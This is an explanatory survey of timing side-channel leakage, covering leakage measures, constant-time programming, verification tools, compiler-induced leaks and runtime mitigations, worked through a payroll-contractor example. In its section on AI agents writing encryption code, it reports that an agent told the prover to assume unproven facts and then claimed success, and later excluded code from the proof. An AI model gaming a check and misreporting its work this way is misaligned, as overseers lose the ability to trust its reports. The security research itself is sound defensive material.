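Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a "small message criterion" to the capacity limit. It restricts leaks by the length of the message, the time it takes to send and how accurately it arrives. For example, the payroll company might decide that nobody should be able to learn 3 bits about an employee within a month with more than 50% accuracy. Accuracy matters because a garbled message may be harmless, and time matters because some secrets lose their value quickly. Moskowitz and Kang suggested that the criterion could be stricter for more sensitive data. They didn't recommend particular values, so the company would still have to judge how valuable its salary data is to an observer.

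### When an average hides the risk

Entropy is an average, and Smith showed that a program can have a small average leak but still be dangerous. He compared two programs, which look like this for a 64-bit secret whose values are all equally likely:

```
All-or-nothing:    if secret is divisible by 8 then show secret

else show 1

Last-nine-bits:    show the last nine bits of secret
```

The all-or-nothing program reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, an average of 8.17 bits. The last-nine-bits program always reveals exactly 9 bits, so by this measure it leaks slightly more. But an observer of the all-or-nothing program can name the secret correctly at least one time in eight, whereas the last-nine-bits program leaves 55 bits to guess.

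| | All-or-nothing | Last-nine-bits |
|---|---|---|
| Average leak by Shannon's measure | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Average number of guesses still needed | About 7 × 10¹⁸ | About 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Leak by Smith's measure | 61 bits | 9 bits |

The average number of guesses is also misleading. It makes the all-or-nothing program look about 400 times safer, because the observer learns almost nothing in seven cases out of eight, and those cases dominate the average.

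Fano's inequality converts Shannon's measure into a minimum chance that a guess will be wrong, but this minimum is often weak. For the program that shows 5 bits of a 32-bit number, it gives at least an 81% chance that a single guess will fail, while the true chance is more than 99.999999%. Smith used the all-or-nothing program to show that no general formula of this type could do much better.

Smith therefore proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. Let V be the probability that an observer who knows how likely each secret is guesses right in one try. The leak is

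log₂ (V after the run / V before the run).

This is called min-entropy leakage, because −log₂ V is known as min-entropy. For example, suppose six voters are each equally likely to choose either of two candidates. The chance of guessing all six votes is 1 in 64. Once the observer knows one candidate's total, which can be anything from 0 to 6, the chance rises to 7 in 64, so the total has leaked log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

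The 7 is also the number of possible totals. Smith proved that when a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, min-entropy leakage is exactly the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. His formulas also imply that k outcomes can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most k, even if some secrets are likelier than others. Counting the outcomes therefore limits how much a run can improve a guess, which Shannon's average doesn't do. With 16 time slots, the contractor's chance of guessing a 20-bit salary can rise from 1 in 1,048,576 to at most 1 in 65,536. But if a tenth of the staff earn the same amount, the chance is already 1 in 10 before the run, and the limit doesn't rule out a correct guess every time.

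Smith acknowledged that one number can't describe every threat. A program that always reveals all but the last three bits of a 64-bit secret also leaks 61 bits. This program is worse than the all-or-nothing program if the observer can try eight guesses. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because its observer knows when a guess is certain to be right.

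### Adding up many runs

The number of bits leaked in one run doesn't determine how much many runs can leak. The questions "is the salary exactly 60,000?" and "is it at least 60,000?" each have two possible answers, so Smith's measure gives each a leak of 1 bit if salaries are equally likely. But ten questions of the first kind can sort salaries into at most 11 groups, while ten well-chosen questions of the second kind can sort them into 1,024.

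The safe assumption is that every run leaks as much as it can. If the observer can distinguish k time slots, n runs leak at most n log₂ k bits, up to the size of the secret. This bound soon becomes useless for encryption software, because a server may use the same key millions of times. Even with two slots, 1,024 runs could reveal every bit of a 1,024-bit key.

Backes and Köpf studied how much an observer who neither knows nor chooses the inputs learns from a given number of measurements. They found that blinding, which hides the number that the software is working on, slows the leak, but that the observer can still eventually learn everything the running times reveal about the key.

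Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*, combined blinding with time slots, a method usually called bucketing. The leak then grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of runs:

at most k log₂(n + 1) bits after n runs.

If every run uses a fresh random input that the observer doesn't know, the order of the results carries no information about the key, so only the number of results in each slot can reveal anything about it. Each of these k totals is between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)ᵏ possible sets of totals. The bound is the logarithm of that number.

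| Runs | 2 slots, inputs chosen by the observer | 2 slots, inputs blinded | 16 slots, inputs chosen by the observer | 16 slots, inputs blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 13 bits | 400 bits | 107 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 20 bits | 4,000 bits | 159 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 40 bits | 4,000,000 bits | 319 bits |

With two slots, a million runs reveal at most 40 bits of a long key. This limit does not protect a salary, which contains only 20 bits.

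The bound holds only if the secret stays the same, the inputs are random and independent, and the observer doesn't know the inputs or see anything except the slots. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) describes a program with ten groups of secrets that differ in running time, where bucketing reduces the times to two slots. An observer who doesn't know the public input sees only two kinds of result, but one who knows it can see how the slot changes from one input to another, and so can identify seven of the ten groups exactly, though not tell the other three apart.

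The contractor's payroll function fails these conditions too. The contractor knows the code and may know public inputs such as the month. A hostile function could reveal a different bit of the salary each month. The order of the results would then matter, so the company could rely only on the larger figure of n log₂ k bits.

For software that does meet the conditions, *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) proved tighter limits that apply directly to the chance of guessing the key in one try. It also showed that a semantically secure public-key encryption system, roughly one whose encrypted messages reveal nothing useful about their contents, stays semantically secure under timing attacks when the software uses both blinding and bucketing. *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior*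 (2018) mentions a newer bound that is about the square root of earlier ones. It also notes that earlier research on bucketing assumed that the same input always takes the same time, which is rarely true of a real machine.

Bounds like these can help a company decide how much protection to use. Doychev (2016), in *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks*, treated the choice as a game between a defender who picks a defence and an attacker who responds to it. In some cases, the defender did better with a defence that leaked a little than with code that leaked nothing, because the leakier defence ran faster and left the system no less secure.

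### Proved limits and measured rates

A figure in bits per second can be either a proven limit or a rate someone has achieved. If the payroll function runs 10 times a second and the contractor can see only 16 slots, the leak can't exceed 40 bits a second. If an experimenter gets 5 bits a second from the same system, the true maximum is between 5 and 40. A cleverer experimenter may raise the lower figure, but the upper one remains valid unless the proof's assumptions are wrong, for example because the contractor can also see how much memory the function uses.

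Pedersen and Askarov leaked 0.98 bytes per second through the garbage collector, but another attack may be faster, so a secret isn't necessarily safe because it would take too long to leak at that rate. The formula r(1 − H(p)) can also make a channel look safer than it is. When p comes from an experiment, the formula gives the capacity only for that experiment's way of sending and reading the signal. A longer pause or better noise filtering could lower the error rate, and halving it from 11% to 5.5% would raise the capacity from 5 to about 7 bits a second.

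A proved limit may be close to what attackers can achieve or far above it. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies encryption devices that use masking, a defence that mixes secret values with random ones. It derives an upper limit on any attack's chance of success after a given number of measurements. In numerical tests, this limit reflected the actual performance of the best possible statistical attack.

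The same reasoning gives a minimum number of attempts. *Mirage* (2026) applies it to services that run large language models. These services can save work by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed. A request that begins with the same text then gets a faster reply, which may reveal what another customer has sent. If the missing part of that customer's text contains H bits of uncertainty and each request leaks at most C bits, an attacker who wants to recover it reliably needs at least about

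H / C requests,

even if the attacker uses each reply to choose the next request. A reply that shows only whether the text was in storage leaks at most 1 bit, so finding 20 unknown bits takes at least 20 requests. An attacker who can test only one complete guess at a time may need far more, up to about a million if all the possibilities are equally likely. The defence in *Mirage* also limits how many different guesses an attacker can test before the system locks them out.

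## What does constant-time programming guarantee?

Programmers who write encryption software usually try to prevent timing leaks instead of measuring them. Their main method is constant-time programming, which has three rules:

- No branch may depend on a secret, and this includes the condition that ends a loop.
- No memory address may depend on a secret, so a program can't use a salary to pick an entry from a table.
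- No secret may go into a variable-speed instruction such as division.

The name "constant-time" is misleading, because the running time may still depend on public data. The rules forbid the usual ways a secret can affect running time, but they don't refer to time itself.

Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, turned the rules into a definition. Suppose something records the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access while a program runs. Write L(s) for the record of a run that starts in state s. The program is constant-time if

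L(s₁) = L(s₂)

for all starting states s₁ and s₂ that agree on public data. A stricter version also records the size of the numbers that go into instructions such as division.

This resembles timing-sensitive noninterference, but L contains no times, so a proof doesn't need a model of the processor's speed. But to conclude that a constant-time program takes equally long for every salary, the company has to assume that two runs with the same record take the same time on a real machine. L also leaves out the program's results, so a function that copies the salary into a public variable is still constant-time. The company therefore also needs a check like Denning and Denning's.

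Almeida and colleagues allow for facts that the program will reveal anyway. For example, the encryption library NaCl checks that a message is authentic before decrypting it, and stops early if it isn't. The result of the check depends on the secret key, so stopping early breaks the rule against branching on secrets. But the program then reports the failure, so an observer who times it learns nothing more. Their full definition lets the programmer mark certain outputs as public, and compares only runs that agree on those outputs as well as on the public inputs.

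### Replacing a branch with a mask

Suppose the payroll function applies a tax rate of 40% to salaries above 100,000 and 25% to the rest:

```
if salary > 100000 then rate := 40 else rate := 25
```

A constant-time version calculates with both rates every time and uses a mask, a number made up entirely of 1s or entirely of 0s, to keep the right one:

```
diff := 100000 - salary
sign := top bit of diff
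mask := 0 - sign
rate := (40 AND mask) OR (25 AND NOT mask)
```

Computers store negative numbers with a 1 in the top bit, so `sign` is 1 only if the salary is above 100,000. They store −1 as a row of 1s, so subtracting `sign` from 0 gives the mask. AND and OR work on each pair of bits separately. Here are the steps for two salaries, with the last eight bits of each binary number:

| Step | Salary of 150,000 | Salary of 80,000 |
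|---|---|---|
| diff | −50,000 | 20,000 |
| sign | 1 | 0 |
| mask | 11111111 | 00000000 |
| 40 AND mask | 00101000 | 00000000 |
| 25 AND NOT mask | 00000000 | 00011001 |
| rate | 00101000, or 40 | 00011001, or 25 |

Both runs of the new version perform the same seven operations in the same order, and there is no branch, so L contains no branch result. In the original version, L contains "true" for one salary and "false" for the other.

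To hide which table entry it uses, a program has to read every entry and mask out the ones it doesn't need, so a lookup in a table of eight tax rates takes eight reads instead of one.

The running time can grow much faster than that. Almeida and colleagues describe a function that copies part of an array, starting at a secret position. The obvious loop tests whether each item is in the right range, and this branch reveals the position. Replacing the branch with a mask still leaks it, because the program keeps writing to the first place in the output until it reaches the secret position, and anyone who can see the memory addresses can tell when it moves on. The constant-time version Almeida and colleagues give tries every input item in every output place, so copying 100 items out of 1,000 takes 100,000 steps instead of 1,000.

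### Checking the rules

Programmers often break these rules without noticing. Amazon's encryption library s2n needed two patches against timing attacks soon after its release, and the second addressed a leak the first had introduced. According to Almeida and colleagues, extensive code review and testing had missed both problems.

"Verifying Constant-Time Implementations" presents ct-verif, a tool that tries to prove that a program is constant-time. It builds a combined program that simulates two runs with the same public data and any two secrets. Before each branch, it adds a check that both runs will go the same way, and before each memory access, a check that both use the same address. An automatic prover then tries to show that none of these checks can fail. A loop that hangs on certain secret salaries would fail a check, because its condition would differ between the two runs.

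Comparing two runs usually takes a lot of computation, since the prover must check every combination of paths through the program. In a constant-time check, both runs must follow the same path, except at branches the programmer has marked as harmless, so the combined program has hardly more paths than the original. For part of the SHA-512 hash function, which came to about 20,000 lines in the prover's language, ct-verif took 39 seconds to build the combined program and 4 seconds to verify it.

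The proof covers code in the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. By that stage, most optimisations are done, but LLVM has not yet chosen the machine instructions. The prototype doesn't check which numbers are used in division, so it would not catch a leak like KyberSlash.

*CT-LLVM* (Zhang and Barthe, 2025) is easier to use because it runs as part of ordinary compilation and doesn't need the programmer to mark the secrets. It treats everything a function receives as secret and checks whether any of that data reaches a branch, an address or a variable-speed instruction. In nine encryption libraries, it could fully analyse an average of 36% of the functions and proved 61% of those constant-time, or about a fifth of all the functions. The other functions it analysed don't necessarily leak, since some of the data it treats as secret is public. Over 90% of the functions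 it couldn't fully analyse called code in another file or code chosen only while the program runs.

In software for the encryption method Kyber, 30 of 41 functions passed. Five of the others used rejection sampling, which draws a random number and tries again if it is outside the permitted range. The number of attempts varies, but it normally reveals nothing useful because the program discards the rejected numbers. Zhang and Barthe note that such code can still satisfy a probabilistic version of the definition.

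Other tools check the program as it runs. TIMECOP uses Valgrind, a debugging tool that can report when a branch or an address depends on memory the program never initialized. TIMECOP marks the secret as uninitialized, so Valgrind reports every branch and address that depends on it. This checks only the path that the run takes, so if a leak occurs only for a rare public input, TIMECOP misses it unless the tester tries that input.

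*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) compares runs with different secrets by counting the executed instructions in each of 13 classes. Any difference in the counts means the secret affected the run. The tool correctly classified a set of known constant-time and leaky examples. But equal counts are weak evidence that code is constant-time, because the method ignores the order of instructions and the state of the cache. A table lookup uses the same instructions whichever entry it reads, so code can pass even if it breaks the rule against secret-dependent memory addresses.

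A tester can also time the program. Dudect runs it many times on two groups of inputs, for example high and low salaries, and uses a standard statistical test to check whether the running times differ. This requires no theory of what causes leaks, so it can detect hardware effects that the other tools don't model. But it covers only the groups that the tester chose, and it doesn't identify the line responsible. With enough measurements, it will also flag differences far too small to matter. The test by Dunsche and colleagues avoids this with its threshold, and it can also use a few early timings to estimate how many more are needed to detect a leak of a given size.

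Many developers use none of these tools. Zhang and Barthe cite a survey of 27 encryption libraries in which 15 used at least one, and 11 of those 15 relied on ctgrind, whose method TIMECOP adopted. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (Tsoupidi, Troubitsyna and Papadimitratos, 2024) lists only two of eleven popular libraries as testing compiled code for timing leaks during development.

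### Twenty-six reports about new signature schemes

The US standards agency NIST is choosing new digital signature schemes that should resist quantum computers, and it requires candidates to withstand timing attacks. In *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) ran four tools on the signing code of 302 versions of 15 schemes, treating the private key as the secret. Two of the tools, dudect and RTLF, use measured running times. The other two are TIMECOP and BINSEC/REL2. BINSEC/REL2 analyzes the compiled program with a symbol in place of part of the secret and produces an example of any violation it finds.

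TIMECOP raised 10,247 alerts from 191 places in the source code, and BINSEC/REL2 raised 598 from 25 places. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 67% of 76 TIMECOP alerts were false, but none of 24 BINSEC/REL2 alerts were. Telling real alerts from false ones was difficult even for experts. The researchers judged one TIMECOP alert to be real and the scheme's developers agreed, but BINSEC/REL2 then showed that the branch always goes the same way, because the code sets the last bit of a secret number to 1 before testing whether the number is zero.

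BINSEC/REL2 made fewer mistakes but covered less code. It ran out of time or memory on every version before reaching the end, so finding no leak in a scheme doesn't prove there is none. In the timing tests, the researchers compared keys by only three bits, one near the beginning, one in the middle and one at the end, so they could miss a leak related to other bits. They also accepted a 9% false-alarm rate in each RTLF test, so three tests could produce at least one false alarm up to 27% of the time.

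After discarding false alarms, they reported 26 issues to the developers:

| Developers' response | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 | Preon read a table entry whose position depended on the key |
| Acknowledged but not fixed | 10 | MAYO multiplied secret numbers, which takes a variable time on some processors |
| Rejected as harmless | 9 | LESS used rejection sampling |
| No answer | 2 | Both were in HAWK |

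All five issues that developers fixed were memory accesses at secret-dependent addresses, which an observer might detect through the cache. The researchers didn't try to recover a key from any of them, so the study doesn't show how many could be exploited in practice. But the schemes' designers were specialists who knew that timing would count in the competition, and some of them still broke one of the best-known rules of constant-time programming.

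### How compilers undo the work

Code that follows every constant-time rule can still leak after it is compiled, because compilers rewrite code to make it faster. Ordinary compilers give programmers no way to mark data as secret. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) found leaks introduced by compilers in 5 of 8 encryption libraries, including one whose source code had been formally proved free of leaks.

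*Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) traces how this happens. LLVM may detect that a mask like the one in the payroll function only chooses between two values, and replace the calculation with a single operation called "select". This does no harm if the final program uses a conditional move, an instruction that chooses between values without a branch. But later optimisations may turn the select into a branch if that is expected to be faster.

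One example came from BearSSL, an encryption library written to be constant-time. Its RSA code reads every entry in a table and masks out all but the one it needs. An inner loop processes each entry piece by piece, using the same mask throughout. Because the mask doesn't change during the inner loop, the LLVM compiler added a test before the loop that skipped it if the mask was zero. The program then did the work only for the secret entry, which the programmer had tried to prevent. The leak appeared with version 18 of LLVM but not with version 12.

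Geimer and Maurice found that switching off a few optimisations in each compiler removed every such leak from their test programs. The average slowdown was only 0.4% to 3.3%, depending on the library and compiler. However, they identified these optimisations by hand from a small set of examples, and say there may be others that cause leaks.

Repairs can fail in the same way. wolfSSL's developers had fixed a leaky table lookup by always reading two parts of the table and masking the result. Zhang and Barthe found that LLVM turned this mask into a select operation too, and that one compiler setting then turned the select into a branch. They treat any select that depends on a secret as a fault because what the compiler will do with it is hard to predict.

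Some compilers have been proven to preserve constant-time behaviour, but Geimer and Maurice say that few projects use them because these compilers support fewer processors and produce slower programs. Programmers can also write the sensitive parts directly in machine instructions, but they must rewrite those parts for every type of processor.

Instructing the compiler directly would be more convenient. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a proposed operation that chooses between two values and that LLVM must not turn into a branch. On most current desktop processors it becomes a conditional move, and on processors without a suitable instruction it becomes a mask that later optimisations do not change. In early tests, it kept code constant-time at every optimisation level. Developers of several encryption libraries wanted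 to use it.

LLVM had not adopted the operation by spring 2026. It never adopted a similar proposal from 2018, and in November 2025 one reviewer, Friedman (*Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, 2025), was "still generally skeptical" of the new one. In an automatic test report on the proposed change dated 22 May 2026 (LLVM, 2026), 88,045 tests passed and one failed, which was the test for the new operation. Even if LLVM adopts the operation, programmers will have to insert it wherever they need it, and it covers only choices between two values. Trail of Bits plans similar protection for arithmetic.

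### When the same steps take different times

Even if a program follows the constant-time rules down to its machine instructions, the processor may run it at a speed that depends on the data. Hertzbleed, an attack published in 2022, exploited the way processors adjust their clock speed to their power draw and temperature. Adjonyo and colleagues explain that the number of 1s in the data affects the clock speed. Two runs can therefore have the same branches and addresses, and even take the same number of clock cycles, but finish at different times because the clock ran at different speeds. The payroll mask has 32 ones for a high salary and none for a low salary, but a single mask would have far too small an effect to measure.

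GoFetch, a 2024 attack, exploited the prefetcher, the part of a processor that loads data into the cache before the program requests it. Some prefetchers check data already in memory and, if a number looks like an address, load whatever is stored there. A secret number can therefore change the contents of the cache even if the program never uses it as an address.

Intel and Arm offer processor modes in which the instructions on a published list take the same time whatever data they work on. On some processors, turning on the mode also turns off the kind of prefetcher that GoFetch exploited. The operating system or the program has to switch the mode on, and the mode doesn't stop the clock speed from changing with power use. Constant-time code is still much safer than ordinary code on such machines, because it removes the largest and most easily measured timing differences. But its guarantee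 depends on a description of the processor that may be incomplete, so Dunsche and colleagues recommend timing the finished program even after it has passed other checks.

### When AI agents write the code

AI agents can now write encryption software and prove many things about it. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents running on GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 write about 78,000 lines in Ada and SPARK, a version of Ada designed for mathematical proof. The code included encryption routines, programs for secure connections and a messaging client. An automatic prover proved all 49,280 statements it had to check, such as that a calculation never overflows. The human supervisor wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

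None of those proofs concerned timing. A proof that a function returns the right answer doesn't limit how long the function takes, and SPARK's prover has no built-in check for constant-time code. Philipp therefore required the agents' code to pass tests with TIMECOP and dudect. Four of the eight groups of encryption routines have a constant-time result from these tools: AES, the X25519 and Ed25519 methods, ML-KEM (the standard version of Kyber) and FrodoKEM. The programs for secure connections have none. The remaining risks Philipp lists include leaks that the tools didn't trigger and the compiler, whose output the proofs don't cover.

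Philipp argues that agents can't be expected to achieve a property without feedback on it, and that constant time therefore had to become a pass-or-fail check. The agents' other mistakes make this plausible. In the SSH software, an agent swapped two pieces of data when calculating a key, and every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified their order. The error was found only when the program exchanged messages with a different SSH program. But Philipp didn't have agents write the same routines without the timing check, so the study can't show how many leaks the check prevented.

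A check is less useful if an agent can get around it. When an agent couldn't prove part of its first ML-KEM code, it told the prover to assume the missing facts and then reported success. A human reviewer caught this. After Philipp banned the practice, an agent excluded many sections of code from the proof instead. TIMECOP and dudect test only particular runs and particular groups of inputs, so an agent could satisfy both with code that still leaks in other cases. Philipp doesn't report that this happened.

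Direct counts of timing faults in AI-written code are scarce. The closest large comparison is *CIPHER*, in which Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave many widely used language models the same Python encryption tasks, with prompts that encouraged insecure code, encouraged secure code or did neither. Asking for secure code reduced some flaws but didn't reliably eliminate them. The study covers encryption mistakes in general, such as reusing a starting value that should be fresh each time, so it doesn't measure how often the code broke the constant-time rules. It does suggest that adding "make this constant-time" to a prompt would be a poor substitute for checking the code.

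Trail of Bits offers a plugin that could provide some of that feedback. According to *constant time analysis*, the plugin searches compiled code for division, branches and comparisons that stop early, and flags those that might involve secrets. It doesn't run the code, so someone still has to decide which warnings matter.

### Why encryption fits the rules better than other code

Encryption routines suit these rules unusually well. A key has a fixed, public length, the number of rounds is usually fixed too, and most of the work is simple integer arithmetic. The routines are also short, and millions of people may rely on the same one, which justifies weeks of expert effort and some loss of speed.

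The payroll function also suits constant-time programming quite well, because the number of tax brackets is fixed and public. But much of the private data a company processes varies in size. If the number of bonuses an employee received is secret, the program has to process the maximum number for everyone. If a name is secret, its length usually is too, so the program has to pad every name to the maximum allowed length.

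Following the constant-time rules can make a search much slower. To find a name in a sorted list of a million records, an ordinary program checks the middle record, discards half the list and repeats, finishing in about 20 steps. The address it reads at each step depends on the name it is looking for. A program that simply applies the rules has to read all million records, about 50,000 times as many as the ordinary program. Programs that sort, spell-check or summarise a letter also choose what to do next based on what they have just read.

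Almeida and colleagues also note that constant-time programming requires low-level languages or knowledge of the compiler. Someone who writes in Python or Haskell doesn't control when the garbage collector runs or how the language carries out a comparison. A function also follows the constant-time rules only if every function it calls does, and ordinary programs call large libraries written without timing in mind.

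Even encryption libraries have contained leaks that their developers overlooked. Before a program can use a key stored as text, it must convert the text into numbers, typically by looking up each character in a table. This step isn't part of the encryption, and according to Zhang and Barthe, nobody checked it with a constant-time tool until 2021, when researchers found that most libraries' conversion code leaked.

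Automatic conversion might help. *Compiler Support for Constant-Time Programs in LLVM*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, proposes a tool that follows secrets through a program and rewrites the branches and memory accesses that depend on them, so the programmer would not have to find them. But a converted search would still need extra reads to hide which record it was looking for.

To guard against a hostile contractor, the company could refuse any function that a tool can't prove constant-time. A deliberate pause on odd salaries needs a branch or loop that depends on the salary, so a sound proof would exclude it along with accidental leaks. Passing a test such as TIMECOP or dudect wouldn't be enough, because the contractor could make the function pause only in a month that the tester didn't try. But the company would also have to reject a lot of harmless code. CT-LLVM couldn't analyse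 most functions even in libraries written by encryption specialists, and Almeida and colleagues found little value in running ct-verif on programs that weren't written to be constant-time.

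## Can a system hide how untrusted code behaves?

If the payroll company doesn't want to reject every function that a tool can't prove constant-time, it can run those functions unchanged and control what other people can observe. It can delay results, schedule when each program uses the processor, remove access to clocks, or run code that handles secrets on separate hardware. These methods don't need the contractor's cooperation, so they also work on hostile code. But each one hides a function's behavior from only some observers, and most need extra time or memory.

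### Holding every result until a deadline

The simplest method is to release every result a fixed time after the call, say one second. If the function finishes early, the system holds the result until then. If the function is still running after one second, the system stops it and seals a default value, such as zero, in place of the pay. This is a form of Lampson's masking, because the company decides how long the run appears to take. The contractor sees a sealed container arrive after one second whatever the salary is, even if the function loops forever on odd salaries.

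For the guarantee to hold, the deadline must not depend on anything the company learned from the salaries, though it may depend on public data such as the month. The default has to look like any other sealed result, and if payroll staff phone the contractor to complain about a zero, they reveal what the seal was hiding. Stopping a function also takes time, which may depend on how much memory it has taken, so the system has to allow for the clean-up. If another program gets the processor as soon as the function finishes, that program's owner may be able to tell when the function finished.

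This method can waste a lot of time. Suppose the company processes its 500 employees' records one after another. The function takes 10 milliseconds for 490 employees, 200 milliseconds for nine who changed jobs during the year, and 5 seconds for one whose record contains twenty years of corrections.

| Deadline for each employee | Time for the whole payroll | Employees who get the default |
|---|---|---|
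| None | 11.7 seconds | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 41 minutes 40 seconds | 0 |
| 200 milliseconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 1 |
| 10 milliseconds | 5 seconds | 10 |

Because of one employee, the company has to wait over 200 times as long to pay everyone correctly as it would without a deadline. Allowing several release times, like the 16 time slots discussed earlier, wastes less time but leaks a few bits in each run.

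Wei, Harris and colleagues report in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels* that a deadline long enough for the slowest possible run makes most general-purpose programs far too slow. Researchers who enforced such deadlines tested them only on short routines that couldn't call the operating system or wait for input. Cutting slow runs short adds less overhead, but a system that did this for queries on private databases still had an overhead of 2.5 to 6 times.

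### Slowing down only after a miss

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes placing a "mitigator" between the program and everyone who receives its output. The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at that time. If an output isn't ready by then, the mitigator adapts by switching to a slower schedule. An epoch is a period in which all the predictions hold, so each missed prediction starts a new one.

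In a simple version, the mitigator doubles its prediction after every miss. Suppose the first prediction is 10 milliseconds and the company sends the function a new salary every 100 milliseconds:

| Salary | Time the function takes | Time until release | What the contractor can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 ms | 10 ms | It took at most 10 ms |
| 2nd | 6 ms | 10 ms | It took at most 10 ms |
| 3rd | 35 ms | 70 ms | It took between 30 and 70 ms |
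| 4th | 12 ms | 40 ms | It took at most 40 ms |
| 5th | 9 ms | 40 ms | It took at most 40 ms |

The third result isn't ready after 10 milliseconds, so the mitigator waits another 20. The result still isn't ready at 30 milliseconds, so the mitigator waits 40 more and releases it at 70. From then on, it holds every result until 40 milliseconds have passed, however quickly the function finishes.

Doubling limits the leak because misses soon become rare. If the first prediction is one unit of time, N misses take at least

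1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1 units.

In T units there can therefore be at most log₂(T + 1) misses, and one more epoch than that. Within an epoch, every output arrives on schedule, so the observer learns only how many arrive before the next miss. If there are M outputs in total, this number has at most M + 1 possible values. The whole leak is then at most

log₂(M + 1) × (log₂(T + 1) + 1) bits.

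The next table applies this formula to a function that runs 1,000 times an hour, with a first prediction of 1 millisecond. The last column shows the limit for 16 time slots when the contractor can choose the inputs.

| Time in use | Limit with predictive mitigation | Limit with 16 time slots |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | 227 bits | 4,000 bits |
| A day | 398 bits | 96,000 bits |
| A year | 827 bits | 35 million bits |

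If the function never takes more than a second, the mitigator stops missing once it allows a full second, and the limit on what can leak in a year falls to 253 bits.

This limit, like the one for time slots, holds for hostile code. But 227 bits is enough to leak eleven 20-bit salaries. A hostile function could also be written to overrun only when a salary is above a million, and the first miss would show the contractor which employee earns that much.

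Some types of web request take longer than others. In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers therefore let the prediction depend on public information such as the type of request. If one missed prediction slowed down every type, one slow image could delay a whole page, but if each type had its own schedule, the possible leak would grow with the number of types. As a compromise, they allow each type a few misses that slow down only that type. After that, its delay depends on the total number of misses across all types.

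In a test on a web page that needed 49 requests, grouping the requests into two types, one for each server, almost tripled the loading time. Dividing them into seven types by server and kind of file added about 30% to the loading time and kept the leak below 850 bits for 100,000 requests. Treating every address as its own type was about as fast but allowed a larger leak.

Zhang, Askarov and Myers built the idea into a programming language in *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (2012). They proved that programs accepted by the language's type checker leak only a bounded amount of information through timing. The proof depends on assumptions about hardware such as instruction caches, and the language makes these assumptions explicit so that chip designers can meet them.

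### Websites that remain easy to recognise

Some secrets can remain exposed even when the total leak is limited. Wei and colleagues tested predictive mitigation on a browser, a database and programs that analyse large networks. Their attacker timed each possible secret input 25 times in advance, then tried to recognise an input from eight new timings. For the Chrome browser, the inputs were 200 popular websites. Without mitigation, the right site was among the attacker's first three guesses 69.8% of the time. Mitigation reduced this to 10.7%. But for nearly 9% of the sites, the attacker's success rate was still above 90%, and some sites became easier to recognise.

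A mitigator can leak little on average and still reveal a particular site if that site's loading time is close to the point at which the mitigator moves to a slower schedule. Suppose it releases 199 of 200 sites after 4 seconds and the other after 8. The average leak by Shannon's measure is less than 0.05 bits, but anyone who observes an 8-second wait knows which site was loaded.

The study doesn't contradict the proved limits, which apply to the total. Its version of the defence also rounded each run up to the end of an epoch. A mitigator that stayed on the slower schedule after a miss, as in the payroll example, would produce fewer such signals but longer waits. The attacker also had eight timings of the same secret, which a contractor who sees each salary once a month would need most of a year to collect. Even so, the company can't assume a low average protects every employee, and Wei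 and colleagues found it hard to predict which inputs would be exposed.

### Running the program once for each level of secrecy

Delaying the output leaves the public and secret parts of a program connected. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) describes a way to separate them by running the whole program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, the public copy gets a placeholder instead of each secret input, and the system releases only that copy's public outputs. The secret copy gets the real inputs, and the system releases only that copy's secret outputs.

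Suppose the payroll program reads a salary, calls the contractor's function, seals the pay and prints "employee 37 done". In the public copy, the function receives a placeholder such as zero, so the message appears at the same time whatever employee 37 earns. The secret copy calculates the real pay, and the system discards that copy's message. If the function hangs on certain salaries, only the secret copy stops.

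Secure multi-execution makes any program noninterfering, even one written to leak secrets. A leaky program keeps running but sends a placeholder in place of the secret. In Devriese and Piessens' example, code on an email page that tries to send a message's text to another company sends the word "undefined". If a program is already secure and finishes, its results stay the same. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) notes that all known methods designed to protect data without false alarms run programs more than once.

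Both copies might otherwise prompt the user for the same input, so the secret copy waits for the public copy to receive it and then reuses it. If the program requests a public input only for certain salaries, the public copy may never request it, and the secret copy then waits forever.

Devriese and Piessens tested two levels on a dual-core computer, using a standard set of JavaScript programs. Running the copies one after the other at least doubled the time for most programs but used little extra memory. Running them side by side took 2% to 25% longer than normal and used 50% to 100% more memory. One program that spent much of its time waiting for input and output ran faster than normal, because each copy did only part of the waiting. More levels would need more copies, and running them all side by side would need more than two cores.

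### Whose turn is it on the processor?

Separate copies can still affect each other if they share a processor. Suppose the two copies take turns and the secret one finishes early when salaries are low. The public copy then has the processor to itself and speeds up, which anyone watching its messages may notice.

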